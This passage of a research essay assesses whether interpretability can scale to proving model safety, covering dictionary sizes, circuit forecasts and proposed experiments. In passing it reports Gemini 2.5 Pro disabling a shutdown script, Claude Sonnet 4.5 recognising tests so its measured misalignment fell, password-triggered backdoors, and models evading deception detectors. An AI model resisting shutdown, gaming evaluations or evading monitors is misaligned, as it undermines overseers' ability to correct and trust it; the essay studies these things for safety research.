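2. Any dictionary that researchers can build will miss some features, most of them rare.
3. A missing feature can take part in dangerous behaviour.
4. Therefore a list without dangerous items does not show that the model is safe.

Olah's comparison of rare features to dark matter supports the second premise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also supports it by observing that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin put the conclusion to Neel Nanda, who leads that team. Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be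 in the remaining 10%, or in the last 1%.

Nanda responds that nobody should expect certainty from any field of safety, and that finding deceptive models with moderate reliability would still be very valuable. The introduction to the interview suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help. On a simple reading, that means detecting any given concept about 81% of the time. If a deceptive plan involved three concepts, each detected independently, a monitor would miss all three less than 1% of the time.

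But the three omissions might not be independent, because an SAE trained on almost no text in which a model deceives its developers could lack all three features. The reply is a good argument for using incomplete dictionaries as monitors, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that a clean list proves safety.

Researchers could also capture rare features with smaller SAEs by training on text where those features are more common, but only for dangers that someone has already thought of. Suppose a feature occurs once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of virology papers. If the rule linking a concept's frequency to dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet carries over, an SAE trained on virology papers would need about 10,000 latents to have an even chance of including the feature, while one trained on general text would need about a billion.

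### Does the list describe the model or its data?

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued in 2025 that a list of activation features may describe the data instead of the model's own structure. Their worry can be set out as follows:

1. An SAE learns whichever latents best reconstruct the activations with few latents active at once.
2. Activations reflect patterns in the text as well as the way the model computes.
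3. Some latents may therefore describe patterns that the model's computation never uses, and some mechanisms that it does use may have no latent.
4. Clearing every latent would then not clear the model.

For example, a model might represent colour and shape separately. If its text often mentions blue squares, an SAE can learn a "blue square" latent and keep one latent active instead of two, even if no later layer uses that combination. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, agreed with a similar view, that SAEs are more like clustering algorithms than a method for finding the directions a model uses. He added that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs because they saw them as a step towards enumerative safety.

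If the argument is right, the dictionary-size curves partly measure the variety of the sampled text rather than the model. A more varied sample could require a larger dictionary even if the model stayed the same.

Researchers can respond by testing what latents do, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they changed activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether its behaviour changed as they expected. Such tests can expose latents that do nothing, but they cannot reveal mechanisms that have no latent. A more thorough response is to take apart the weights instead of the activations. One method for this is parameter decomposition, which Goodfire lists among the field's promising new techniques, citing work by Bushnaq and colleagues. A complete list would then consist of mechanisms in the weights, and existing measurements of SAE dictionaries would not show how long it would be.

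### What would an automated review cost?

If a list is too long for people to read, AI systems might read it for them. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) uses a model with only 8 billion parameters to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* rates them equal to or slightly better than human work and calls the process cheap.

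We can estimate the cost of labelling a whole dictionary with a simple formula:

cost = number of latents × (tokens to explain each + tokens to check each) × price per token

Suppose an AI system reads 5,000 tokens of examples to explain a latent and another 15,000 to check the explanation on new text. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, this costs one cent per latent. Suppose also that the system flags one in 1,000 harmless latents as dangerous, and that a person needs ten minutes to clear each false alarm.

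| List | Latents | Cost of labelling and checking | Working years to clear false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary | 12 million | $120,000 | 1 |
| Olah's estimate for the same layer | 1.3 billion | $13 million | about 110 |
| The same number in each of 100 layers | 130 billion | $1.3 billion | about 11,000 |

The first two lists are affordable, and a large AI company could pay for the third. The number of people available would limit the review well before the computing bill did. A lower rate of false alarms would help, but a system tuned to raise fewer alarms would probably also miss more of the dangerous latents. Researchers could estimate how many it misses by planting a danger in a model and seeing whether the review finds it. Google DeepMind describes an exercise in which one team trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers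 had to discover it. It cautions that these researchers also had the training data, including some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

Reviewing the connections between latents would cost much more. Two layers with 12 million latents each have 144 trillion possible pairs, so at a cent per pair the review would cost $1.4 trillion. Reviewing only the 100 strongest connections from each latent in the first layer would cost $12 million, but someone would then have to show that the rest are harmless, even in combination.

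The estimate also assumes that the dictionary already exists. With current methods, building one for every layer would take more compute than training the model did, so labelling would probably take less compute than building the dictionaries.

We can't use the same price-per-item calculation to estimate the cost of proving completeness, because we don't know how many items the search missed. Testing gives a statistical answer. To be 95% confident that a dangerous behaviour occurs less than once in a trillion tokens, researchers would have to observe about 3 trillion tokens without seeing it.

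A frontier developer could run such a test, but the result would apply only to inputs like those in the sample. A model that misbehaves when its prompt contains a particular password would probably pass, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token prompts and a sample can include very few of them. Enumerative safety was supposed to overcome this limit, but it has the same limit if researchers use samples of text to show that their list is complete.

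### Should researchers give up on complete explanations?

Introducing his July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". In the December essay, the Google DeepMind team turned this judgement into a research policy. The team argues that near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach and that partial understanding has already proved useful. It concludes that most additional researchers would do more good working on concrete safety problems and measuring their success on practical tasks.

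Several of the team's reasons for the first premise match the measurements. SAE errors show no sign of disappearing, backup mechanisms make ablations hard to interpret, and inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. The team also points to long reasoning and tool use. Most measured circuit sizes are for a single next-token prediction. A model that works through a problem in 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 such predictions, each of which depends on earlier ones. If it also runs programs or searches the web, the results can change what it does next. We can infer almost nothing from existing trends about how much long reasoning and tool use add to the size of an explanation.

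For the second premise, the team cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers corrected an alignment test without knowing much about how the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

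The team acknowledges that it cannot rule out success with more time and investment. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report mainly negative results from trying to use SAEs on practical tasks and say the team still follows the pragmatic approach.

OpenAI's Leo Gao defended the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also published in December 2025. He argues roughly as follows:

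1. In 2022, researchers needed over two dozen attention heads to explain a simple behaviour, and they left the MLPs out. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six attention channels and neurons.
2. Researchers can measure further progress, because the strictest tests still give every existing explanation a score of zero.
3. Understanding a model's mechanisms can settle questions that its outward behaviour cannot, such as whether it is scheming, and may carry over to very different future systems.
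4. Therefore full understanding is worth pursuing, even though it may turn out to be impossible.

The reduction in the first premise is large. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small have 1,664 channels in total (64 each), about 280 times as many as the new circuits use. But the new circuits come from models that OpenAI trained to have small circuits. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder and guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. Until someone does that, the two results come from different kinds of model and do not form a trend.

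Scores of zero are also little help in forecasting, because they show that researchers have a long way to go but not how fast they are progressing. As with the share of loss recovered, the same score on a weaker test can mean different things at different model sizes. According to a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the same KL divergence probably means that an approximation has destroyed far more internal structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Gao's own near-term target is modest. He thinks better metrics could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018.

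One commenter under Gao's essay objected that no person can hold all of a model's detail in mind. Even the weaker goal of being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, has this problem. A perfect answer would also have to show that "there's no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer", which means dealing with the whole model. The commenter had once hoped that strong but imperfect arguments would be enough, but backup heads, and heads that push against the right answer, make even those hard to find.

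The objection explains why proof takes so much more work than labelling. An AI system can label a neuron using examples of when it activates, but showing that the neuron can never help the model write malicious code requires considering every route from that neuron to the output. A neuron in GPT-2 small reads from 768 numbers and writes to 768 numbers, and every later layer can read what it writes.

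In OpenAI's sparsely trained model, the four central parts of the circuit for closing strings have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so an examiner could inspect each one. Sparsity may therefore help more with completeness than with labelling, but only in models that cost too much to build at frontier scale.

A second commenter defended the ambitious goal for a different reason. If developers train or select models using a pragmatic signal, such as a deception detector, they encourage models that evade it. A deeper understanding might hold up better and help developers correct the problem at its source. This commenter thinks the existing research programmes could make progress with ten years of effort, perhaps with AI systems doing a lot of the work. This supports continuing the research, but one can accept it and still doubt that anyone will complete the list in time for the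 next few generations of models.

Evidence from very small networks suggests that size is not the only obstacle. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, responded to the debate by releasing *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. It includes both transformers and recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next larger one it studied in depth has 432, few enough to list on a page, but ARC does not fully understand it despite substantial effort.

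ARC's failure does not contradict successes with larger circuits, because ARC uses a demanding standard. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes that researchers should be able to estimate a network's loss by deduction, without running it on sample inputs, at least as accurately as they could by sampling with the same amount of compute. This standard is closer to what enumerative safety needs than a faithfulness score is, because the conclusion would not depend on which inputs someone tested. Hilton reports that the standard can be surprisingly hard to meet even for networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

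### Which aims need less than a full list?

Many uses of interpretability do not require researchers to explain the whole model. The measurements that matter depend on what they want to establish.

| Aim | What researchers have to find | Measurements that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Show that nothing in the model is dangerous | Every feature and connection that matters on any input | Dictionary size, missing features, union of circuits, compute-equivalent loss |
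| Show that the model lacks one dangerous ability | Every route to that ability | Number of alternative circuits, rare features in that subject |
| Explain one incident | The parts that mattered in that case | Size and completeness of attribution graphs |
| Discover unexpected concepts | Some of the features, with no need for all of them | How common a concept must be to get a latent |
| Watch for one known concept | A direction in the activations | The detector's error rate on new inputs |

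Showing that a model lacks one dangerous ability is the closest of these to full enumeration, because it also involves proving that something is absent, though it covers a narrower subject. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When a user asked for directions to the tower, the model gave a route to Rome. But the edit may have drowned out the old fact instead of removing it. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". Nanda argues that attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge often suppress it instead of removing it, and that someone with full control of the model can undo the suppression fairly easily.

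For enumerative safety, the number of circuits that could do the same job matters more than the size of any one circuit. In the Pythia copying experiments, larger models seemed to have more of these interchangeable circuits. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, ruling out such an ability will become harder as models grow, even if better methods keep finding smaller circuits for it.

Explaining an incident may not require a circuit. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, Google DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its assigned maths problems. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. Attribution graphs are an option when the written reasoning is missing or misleading. A graph only has to be complete for the incident being explained, so it can leave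 out most of the model and still be good enough.

Developers can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to monitor a known concept. Shah and Farquhar report that the interpretability team helped put probes into Google's production defences against misuse. Whether a probe works has almost nothing to do with the size of a full explanation. SAEs are more useful when researchers do not know what to look for, and a larger dictionary helps because it captures rarer concepts, even if it never captures all of them.

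Another option is to train AI systems to answer questions about activations directly. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* recommends this approach and describes the ambitious alternative as "very indirect and potentially impossible". In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, which the assistant reads as a short list of active concepts. *Activation Oracles* presents language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Although not trained for the task, these models uncovered misaligned goals that other models had acquired through fine-tuning.

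In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models to describe their own features, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model trained this way may also learn the mistakes in those results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, quotes researchers who built a similar system and warned that it could describe structure that is not present in the activations. Someone who relied on such a system to review a long list would need an independent way to check its descriptions, and the estimate above should include the work of checking them.

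## Why can the same measurements support opposite forecasts, and which new ones would decide?

Existing measurements cover small models and easy tasks, and curves that nearly agree there can diverge widely at frontier scale. The same handful of circuits can support a forecast of 200 edges or 98,000 for a model with a trillion parameters. Better-designed experiments could narrow the range of forecasts considerably, and outside researchers could run many of them on open models. Measuring an explanation in bits or by the length of a proof removes some of the ambiguity, but the practical results so far come from small networks.

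### One set of circuits, many forecasts

The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found have 409 edges in Pythia-70m and 2,277 in Pythia-1.4b. Suppose that circuit size follows a power law, so that edges are proportional to N^b in a model with N parameters. The two circuits then give

b = ln(2,277 ÷ 409) ÷ ln(1.4 billion ÷ 70 million) ≈ 0.573

A trillion-parameter model is about 714 times the size of Pythia-1.4b, so its circuit would have 2,277 × 714^0.573 edges, or about 98,000. Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

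| Curve | Edges at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|
| Power law through Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b | 98,000 |
| Logarithmic curve through the same two models | 6,400 |
| Power law through Pythia-160m and Pythia-1.4b | 9,800 |
| Power law through Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b | 200 |
| The same pair, with one search threshold for both | 2,200 |

None of these figures is a prediction. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so it passes exactly through any two points, and its perfect fit is no evidence that it has the right shape. Fitting a power law to all five models gives a best estimate of about 27,000 edges, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 5 to about 130 million. Even that interval assumes that a power law is correct and that the models scatter around it at random.

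### Why the curves disagree

The five models span a factor of 20 in size, and the forecast extends a further factor of 714, so a small change in the slope greatly changes the predicted value. The slope is uncertain partly because other things change along with the number of parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that five models are too few to separate the effects of size from those of the graph's layout, the model's skill at the task and the number of redundant routes. They suspect that skill matters most, since Pythia-70m does poorly at the task and behaves differently from the rest.

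They also show that comparisons across models can easily mislead. When they pooled circuits from all five models, the circuit fraction correlated at 0.96 with the share of a circuit's edges common to every group of words, but within single models the average correlation was 0.01. The strong correlation came entirely from differences between models, any of which could have caused it.

A model's layout alone can change a forecast. If we relate circuit size to the number of edges in the model's graph instead of the number of parameters, the circuits of Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b imply a circuit of about 21,000 edges for a model with 60 layers of 96 heads, and 41,000 for one with 100 layers of 128 heads. Both models could have a trillion parameters. Venkatesh goes further and concludes, from two unmatched model families, that the difficulty of interpreting a model does not rise steadily with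 size.

All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. Pythia can therefore show how circuits change with size when data is fixed, but not how they change when data grows too, as it does for frontier models.

The copying task also doesn't get harder as models grow, and the four larger Pythia models already do it nearly perfectly. Their circuits might stay small because capable models work efficiently, or because copying needs few parts. The abilities that distinguish a frontier model from a small one might need much larger circuits, and measuring an easy task could not show this.

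The size of even a well-measured circuit depends on the test it has to pass. The Pythia circuits keep 84% to 98% of the model's accuracy when the edges outside them carry activations from a corrupted prompt. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced those activations with averages, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zeros it fell to near chance in the larger models. Circuits would presumably need more edges to pass the tests with averages and zeros, but nobody knows how many more, or whether that number grows with model size.

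Studies also use different units, and the obvious ones may not match how models represent information. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers. Changing the unit can change both the size of an explanation and how fast it grows. In Gemma, adding a second task barely lengthened the list of heads and MLPs but nearly doubled the list of neurons.

Search quality can similarly distort the trend, because every measured size is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adequate circuit, and that bound may be looser for larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of tiny networks in which the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. If that holds for language models, a search that stops at the first adequate circuit becomes less likely to find the smallest one as models grow.

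### Two unknowns in the dictionary curves

Forecasts of dictionary size depend on rare features, which existing samples miss. When Bereska and colleagues estimated the effective number of features in Pythia-70m, their figure stopped changing after about 20,000 samples. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would probably not appear in those samples. Two models could have all the same features among those common enough to measure, while one had ten million rarer features and the other had ten billion.

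The floor on SAE error is uncertain for a different reason. Researchers infer it from a fitted formula, and have not reached it by building a dictionary so large that further growth stops helping. To see how much the formula matters, take the curve that OpenAI fitted to GPT-4 with 32 active latents and compare it with a power law that has no floor but gives the same error at 1 million and 16 million latents:

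| Latents | Error with a floor | Error without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| 4 million | 0.324 | 0.326 |
| 16 million | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| 1 trillion | 0.215 | 0.149 |

Between 1 million and 16 million latents, the two curves differ by at most about half a percent. Beyond that range, one levels off at about 0.2 and the other falls towards zero, so the same data support opposite forecasts. Measurements over a wider range separate the two better, but the curve could still change beyond the largest dictionary measured.

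### A matched family of models

The most informative experiment on circuit size would use one family of models with the same mixture of training text, attention design and ratio of depth to width. One version would increase the amount of training text with model size, and another would keep it fixed. For each task and several kinds of ablation, researchers would plot circuit size against faithfulness, from a rough approximation to a nearly perfect match, rather than choose one circuit per model.

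Researchers could train eight models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 100 million to 100 billion parameters. If circuit sizes scattered by about 30% around a power law, the 95% interval for a trillion-parameter model would extend a factor of 2.4 above and below the forecast. With the five Pythia circuits, it extends a factor of about 5,000 each way.

If circuits at a fixed level of faithfulness stopped growing as models got larger, explanations of single behaviours would probably stay near their present size. If they grew with the square root of the number of parameters, a model 100 times larger would need circuits 10 times larger. Circuits could also level off at 80% faithfulness but keep growing at 99%. Current methods could then produce good summaries of large models but not the near-complete accounts that enumerative safety requires.

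Researchers should also vary the search budget by repeating each search with two, four and eight times as much computing. If the extra computing shrinks the circuits found in large models more than those found in small ones, part of the apparent growth in circuit size comes from the search. They could include networks small enough to search exhaustively, to measure how much larger the method's circuits usually are than the smallest possible ones.

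*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains models with a built-in module for concepts at different levels of compute and tests whether several measures of interpretability improve predictably. Earlier work on whether interpretability scales mostly enlarged the tool, such as a probe, and kept the model the same. Because the models in this study are designed to be interpretable, predictable improvement in them would not show that ordinary models improve predictably too.

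### Harder tasks and more of them

Researchers could test whether harder abilities need larger explanations by matching the difficulty of the task to each model. For addition, they could use the longest sums that a model gets right 80% of the time. For copying, they could increase the distance between the two occurrences of a phrase until accuracy falls to 80%. If the circuits for these harder tasks stayed about the same size from model to model, easy tasks would be a fair guide to how explanation size changes with scale. If they grew while circuits for easy tasks stayed the same size, the Pythia counts would greatly understate the size of the explanations needed for a frontier model.

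A model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time may have a partly formed mechanism for it, as Pythia-70m seems to have for copying. Researchers would therefore also need to examine slightly easier versions of each task, to check that a change in circuit size reflects the task rather than an unreliable skill.

Six tasks are too few to show how quickly circuits start to overlap. For every model in the family, researchers could draw a thousand predictions at random from ordinary text, find a circuit for each, and plot the total number of distinct parts as they add the circuits in random order. A curve that flattens would mean that the model assembles its behaviour from a limited stock of parts, while one that keeps climbing would mean that any sample small enough to analyse misses most of them. If larger models reuse more of their parts, their curves should flatten earlier.

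The union also levels off when a model runs out of units, so researchers would have to count a unit again whenever it takes on a new role.

### Features planted at known frequencies

The checks for London boroughs and chemical elements in Claude 3 Sonnet could not distinguish a feature that the SAE missed from one that the model never had. Planted features would remove this ambiguity, because researchers would know that each feature exists and exactly how often it occurs. The simplest way to plant one is to add a fixed direction to a model's activations at a chosen rate, such as once in every 100,000 tokens, and then train an SAE on the altered activations.

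In a more realistic version, developers could plant facts about several hundred invented people in the training text, mentioning some once in 100,000 tokens and others once in a billion, and test which people the trained model can answer questions about. They would then train dictionaries of several sizes and record the rarest person with a latent in each. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, a dictionary with ten times as many latents should include people who are about ten times rarer. If frequencies fall faster, with α at 0.5, it should include people about 32 times rarer.

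If some people never get a latent of their own even though the model can answer questions about them, that would support the view that models store such facts as combinations of common features. It would also lower estimates like Olah's 1.3 billion features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Planting known features also lets researchers calibrate a method of counting them. Bereska and colleagues built 100 toy networks that each squeezed 20 known features through 5 neurons. The feature counts they estimated with SAEs correlated at 0.94 with those they computed directly from the networks' weights. Researchers could test the error floor in the same way, using artificial activations made entirely from known features. If an SAE still showed a floor on such data, the cause would be the SAE rather than some structure peculiar to language models.

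Planted features can show which frequencies a dictionary covers, but the number of rarer features that a model developed by itself would still have to be extrapolated.

### A forecast registered in advance

Researchers who already know the answer can usually find a curve that fits it, so a stronger test is to publish the forecast, the search procedure and the pass mark before anyone examines the largest model. Pythia-12b, the largest model in its family, would be a convenient target for the copying task. The power law through Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b predicts 7,800 edges for Pythia-12b, the logarithmic curve predicts 3,600, and the power law through Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b predicts 1,000.

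One measurement could eliminate at least one of these curves if the rule for choosing the threshold was also fixed beforehand. Moving to a neighbouring threshold changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three, which is enough to change which forecast the measurement supports.

Pythia-12b has about 1.06 million edges in its graph, so an edge-by-edge search would take roughly 110 times as much compute as on Pythia-1.4b. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours for all their searches. A registered test on one task with a few repetitions would be expensive for a university group but not impossible.

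### Counting bits instead of parts

A list of 200 neurons and a list of 200 heads have the same length but may contain very different amounts of information. Description length measures an explanation by the number of bits needed to send it to someone else. Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, define it for an SAE as

description length = bits for the latents' activations + bits for the decoder

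The SAE's decoder turns latents back into activations. For a chosen error limit, the best SAE is the one with the shortest total description.

This definition penalises dictionaries that are too fine. With 16 million latents, identifying each active one takes about 24 bits, or 768 bits for the 32 active on a token. A dictionary with one latent for every possible activation would have only one active latent to identify per token, but its decoder would be impossibly long. The measure therefore has a best dictionary size, unlike a raw count of latents.

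How fast circuits grow also depends on whether we count their edges or the bits needed to identify those edges. Identifying 409 of the 1,324 edges in Pythia-70m's graph takes about 1,200 bits, while identifying 2,277 of the 80,581 in Pythia-1.4b's takes about 15,000. The number of edges grew by a factor of 5.6, but the number of bits grew by a factor of about 13 because each edge is chosen from many more possibilities. A forecast in bits would therefore be steeper than one in edges, even though both describe the same circuits. The bit count depends on how researchers draw the graph, and it covers only which edges are in the circuit, not what they do.

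### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the search for short descriptions to a model's weights. Braun and colleagues introduced an early version in 2025, called attribution-based parameter decomposition, and researchers first tried the approach mainly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of the 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers as a sum

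W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent that reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A separate network predicts which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Training keeps the number of needed subcomponents small, but also requires the model's output to stay the same when the others are switched off, wholly or partly, in any combination. An adversary looks for the combination that changes the output most.

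Without the adversary, one could cheat by inventing a separate component to produce the right output for every training example. The result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The strict requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If two texts need different sets of subcomponents, switching on both sets should still give the right output for both.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about 10,000. The model needed 205 of them for an average token. The full set is therefore only about 49 times as large as the set for an average token, which suggests that the union across tokens levels off early in this model. However, the count excludes any subcomponent whose average importance is below one in a million, so it would miss a mechanism needed once in ten million tokens.

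The decomposition has hardly compressed the model's weights. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 of them contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. The decomposition has, however, organised the weights into parts that people can study, and only 2% of these parts matter at a time.

The researchers minimise the description of the weights that the model uses on an input, which they acknowledge is a proxy for what people want, a short description of the computation. They say that the field has no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

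The faithfulness results also depend on the test. With all subcomponents switched on, the decomposed model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training. That figure fell to 27% when the unneeded subcomponents were switched off by random amounts, and to between 8% and 12% with stricter choices. The adversary did much more damage when it searched for longer. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320.

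Bushnaq and colleagues do not want perfect resistance to the adversary, because the adversary can exploit meaningless noise in parts of the model that normally do nothing. They do not know how much resistance is enough. Comparing the number of subcomponents across models would require giving the adversary an equal chance against each model, and it is unclear what that means when the models differ in size.

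### A bound that needs no parts

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) offers a bound on description length that requires no choice of unit. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender transmits the correct answers one at a time, using fewer bits when the network predicts them well, and both sides train on each answer as it arrives. At the end the receiver has both the answers and the trained network, so the message must have contained the information in the network.

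The regret is roughly the number of extra bits used because the network predicted worse during training than at the end. The paper proves that the regret is an upper bound on a form of the network's description length. Developers can estimate it from a training curve, which they already record.

To get a sense of scale, suppose that a model sees each token once and that its reducible loss after t tokens is proportional to t^−β. If the reducible loss ends at r after D tokens, the regret is

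Σ (loss at token t − final loss) ≈ D × r × β ÷ (1 − β)

In Michaud, Liu and colleagues' theory of separate skills, β equals α ÷ (1 + α), so the regret simplifies to α × r × D. With their α of 0.083, a final reducible loss (r) of 0.3 nats per token and 10 trillion tokens (D), the regret is about 45 gigabytes. By comparison, a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes.

By the same algebra, the regret grows as D^(1/(1+α)), the same rate as the number of skills in the theory. Both calculations start from the same loss curve, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Still, the regret can be used to forecast how the information in a model grows without choosing between heads, neurons and latents.

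This bound includes memorised facts and does not show how to make the information readable. It could be far above the length of the best explanation of how a model does something dangerous, and a small bound would not mean that anyone could find the explanation. It would mainly be useful as a check on other measures. If the number of features or subcomponents grew much faster than the bound, researchers could reasonably suspect that their method was splitting them unnecessarily.

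### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to prove something about it without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to.

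The team then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a given figure. Each proof uses part of the explanation to avoid checking some cases, and makes worst-case assumptions about everything the explanation leaves out. A proof's length is the amount of calculation it requires, and its tightness is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the actual accuracy.

| Proof | Calculation, in operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
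|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's three paths and ignore the order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using a little understanding of the model made the proof about four million times shorter and loosened its guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loosened the guarantee by 25 more points, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof has to allow for every deviation. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. Proof length and tightness together therefore measure how compact and how accurate an explanation is, without anyone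 having to decide what counts as a part.

The obstacle is small errors that have no known pattern. The part of the model that directs attention is a product of four matrices, and a simplified version of the whole product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem would be worse in deeper models. If the worst-case error doubled at each of 100 layers, it would grow by a factor of about 10^30. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

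*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations. It also lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the method. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has since adopted a similar standard for its *AlgZoo* networks.

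Proof length cannot yet help forecast anything about a frontier model, but researchers could use it to study how quickly unexplained errors build up with depth, which matters for the forecast. They could train transformers with one to six layers on the same task and measure how much computation it takes to guarantee 90% of each model's accuracy. If the proofs lengthened steadily with each layer, there would be some hope of extending them to larger models, but if they soon took as much computation as checking every input, larger models would need a different kind of argument.

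### Which tests need a laboratory's access

Outside researchers can run the proof experiment, the registered forecast on Pythia-12b and the union experiment on open models. They can also add artificial features to an open model's activations, or train a small model on text with invented people in it. They need a model with public training text, such as Pythia, to make claims about how often a natural feature occurs.

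Training a matched family of models is practical at moderate sizes. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 800,000 hours on an H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on a tenth as much text would take about 8,000 hours. With eight models up to 10 billion parameters, the forecast interval at a trillion parameters would be a factor of 3.5 either way, compared with 2.4 for a family that reaches 100 billion. Both figures assume that the curve keeps its shape, and the larger family would test that assumption up to ten times the model size.

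Measuring frontier models requires access to activations and weights that the developers of closed models keep private, and often to the training text. It also requires computing power that few others have. An edge-by-edge search for one circuit in a dense trillion-parameter model with 100 layers of 128 heads would take roughly 700,000 times as much computation as in Pythia-1.4b. If the smaller search took ten GPU-hours, the larger would take 7 million, so even a frontier laboratory would have to use a faster method, after checking on smaller models that it does not make circuits look larger than they are.

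Developers could help without releasing a model by publishing training curves, the error of their dictionaries at each size, and the frequencies of the concepts in those dictionaries. They could also let outside researchers register forecasts, after which the developers would carry out the agreed measurement internally. To test planted facts in a frontier model, developers would have to add the facts to the training text at known frequencies before training begins.
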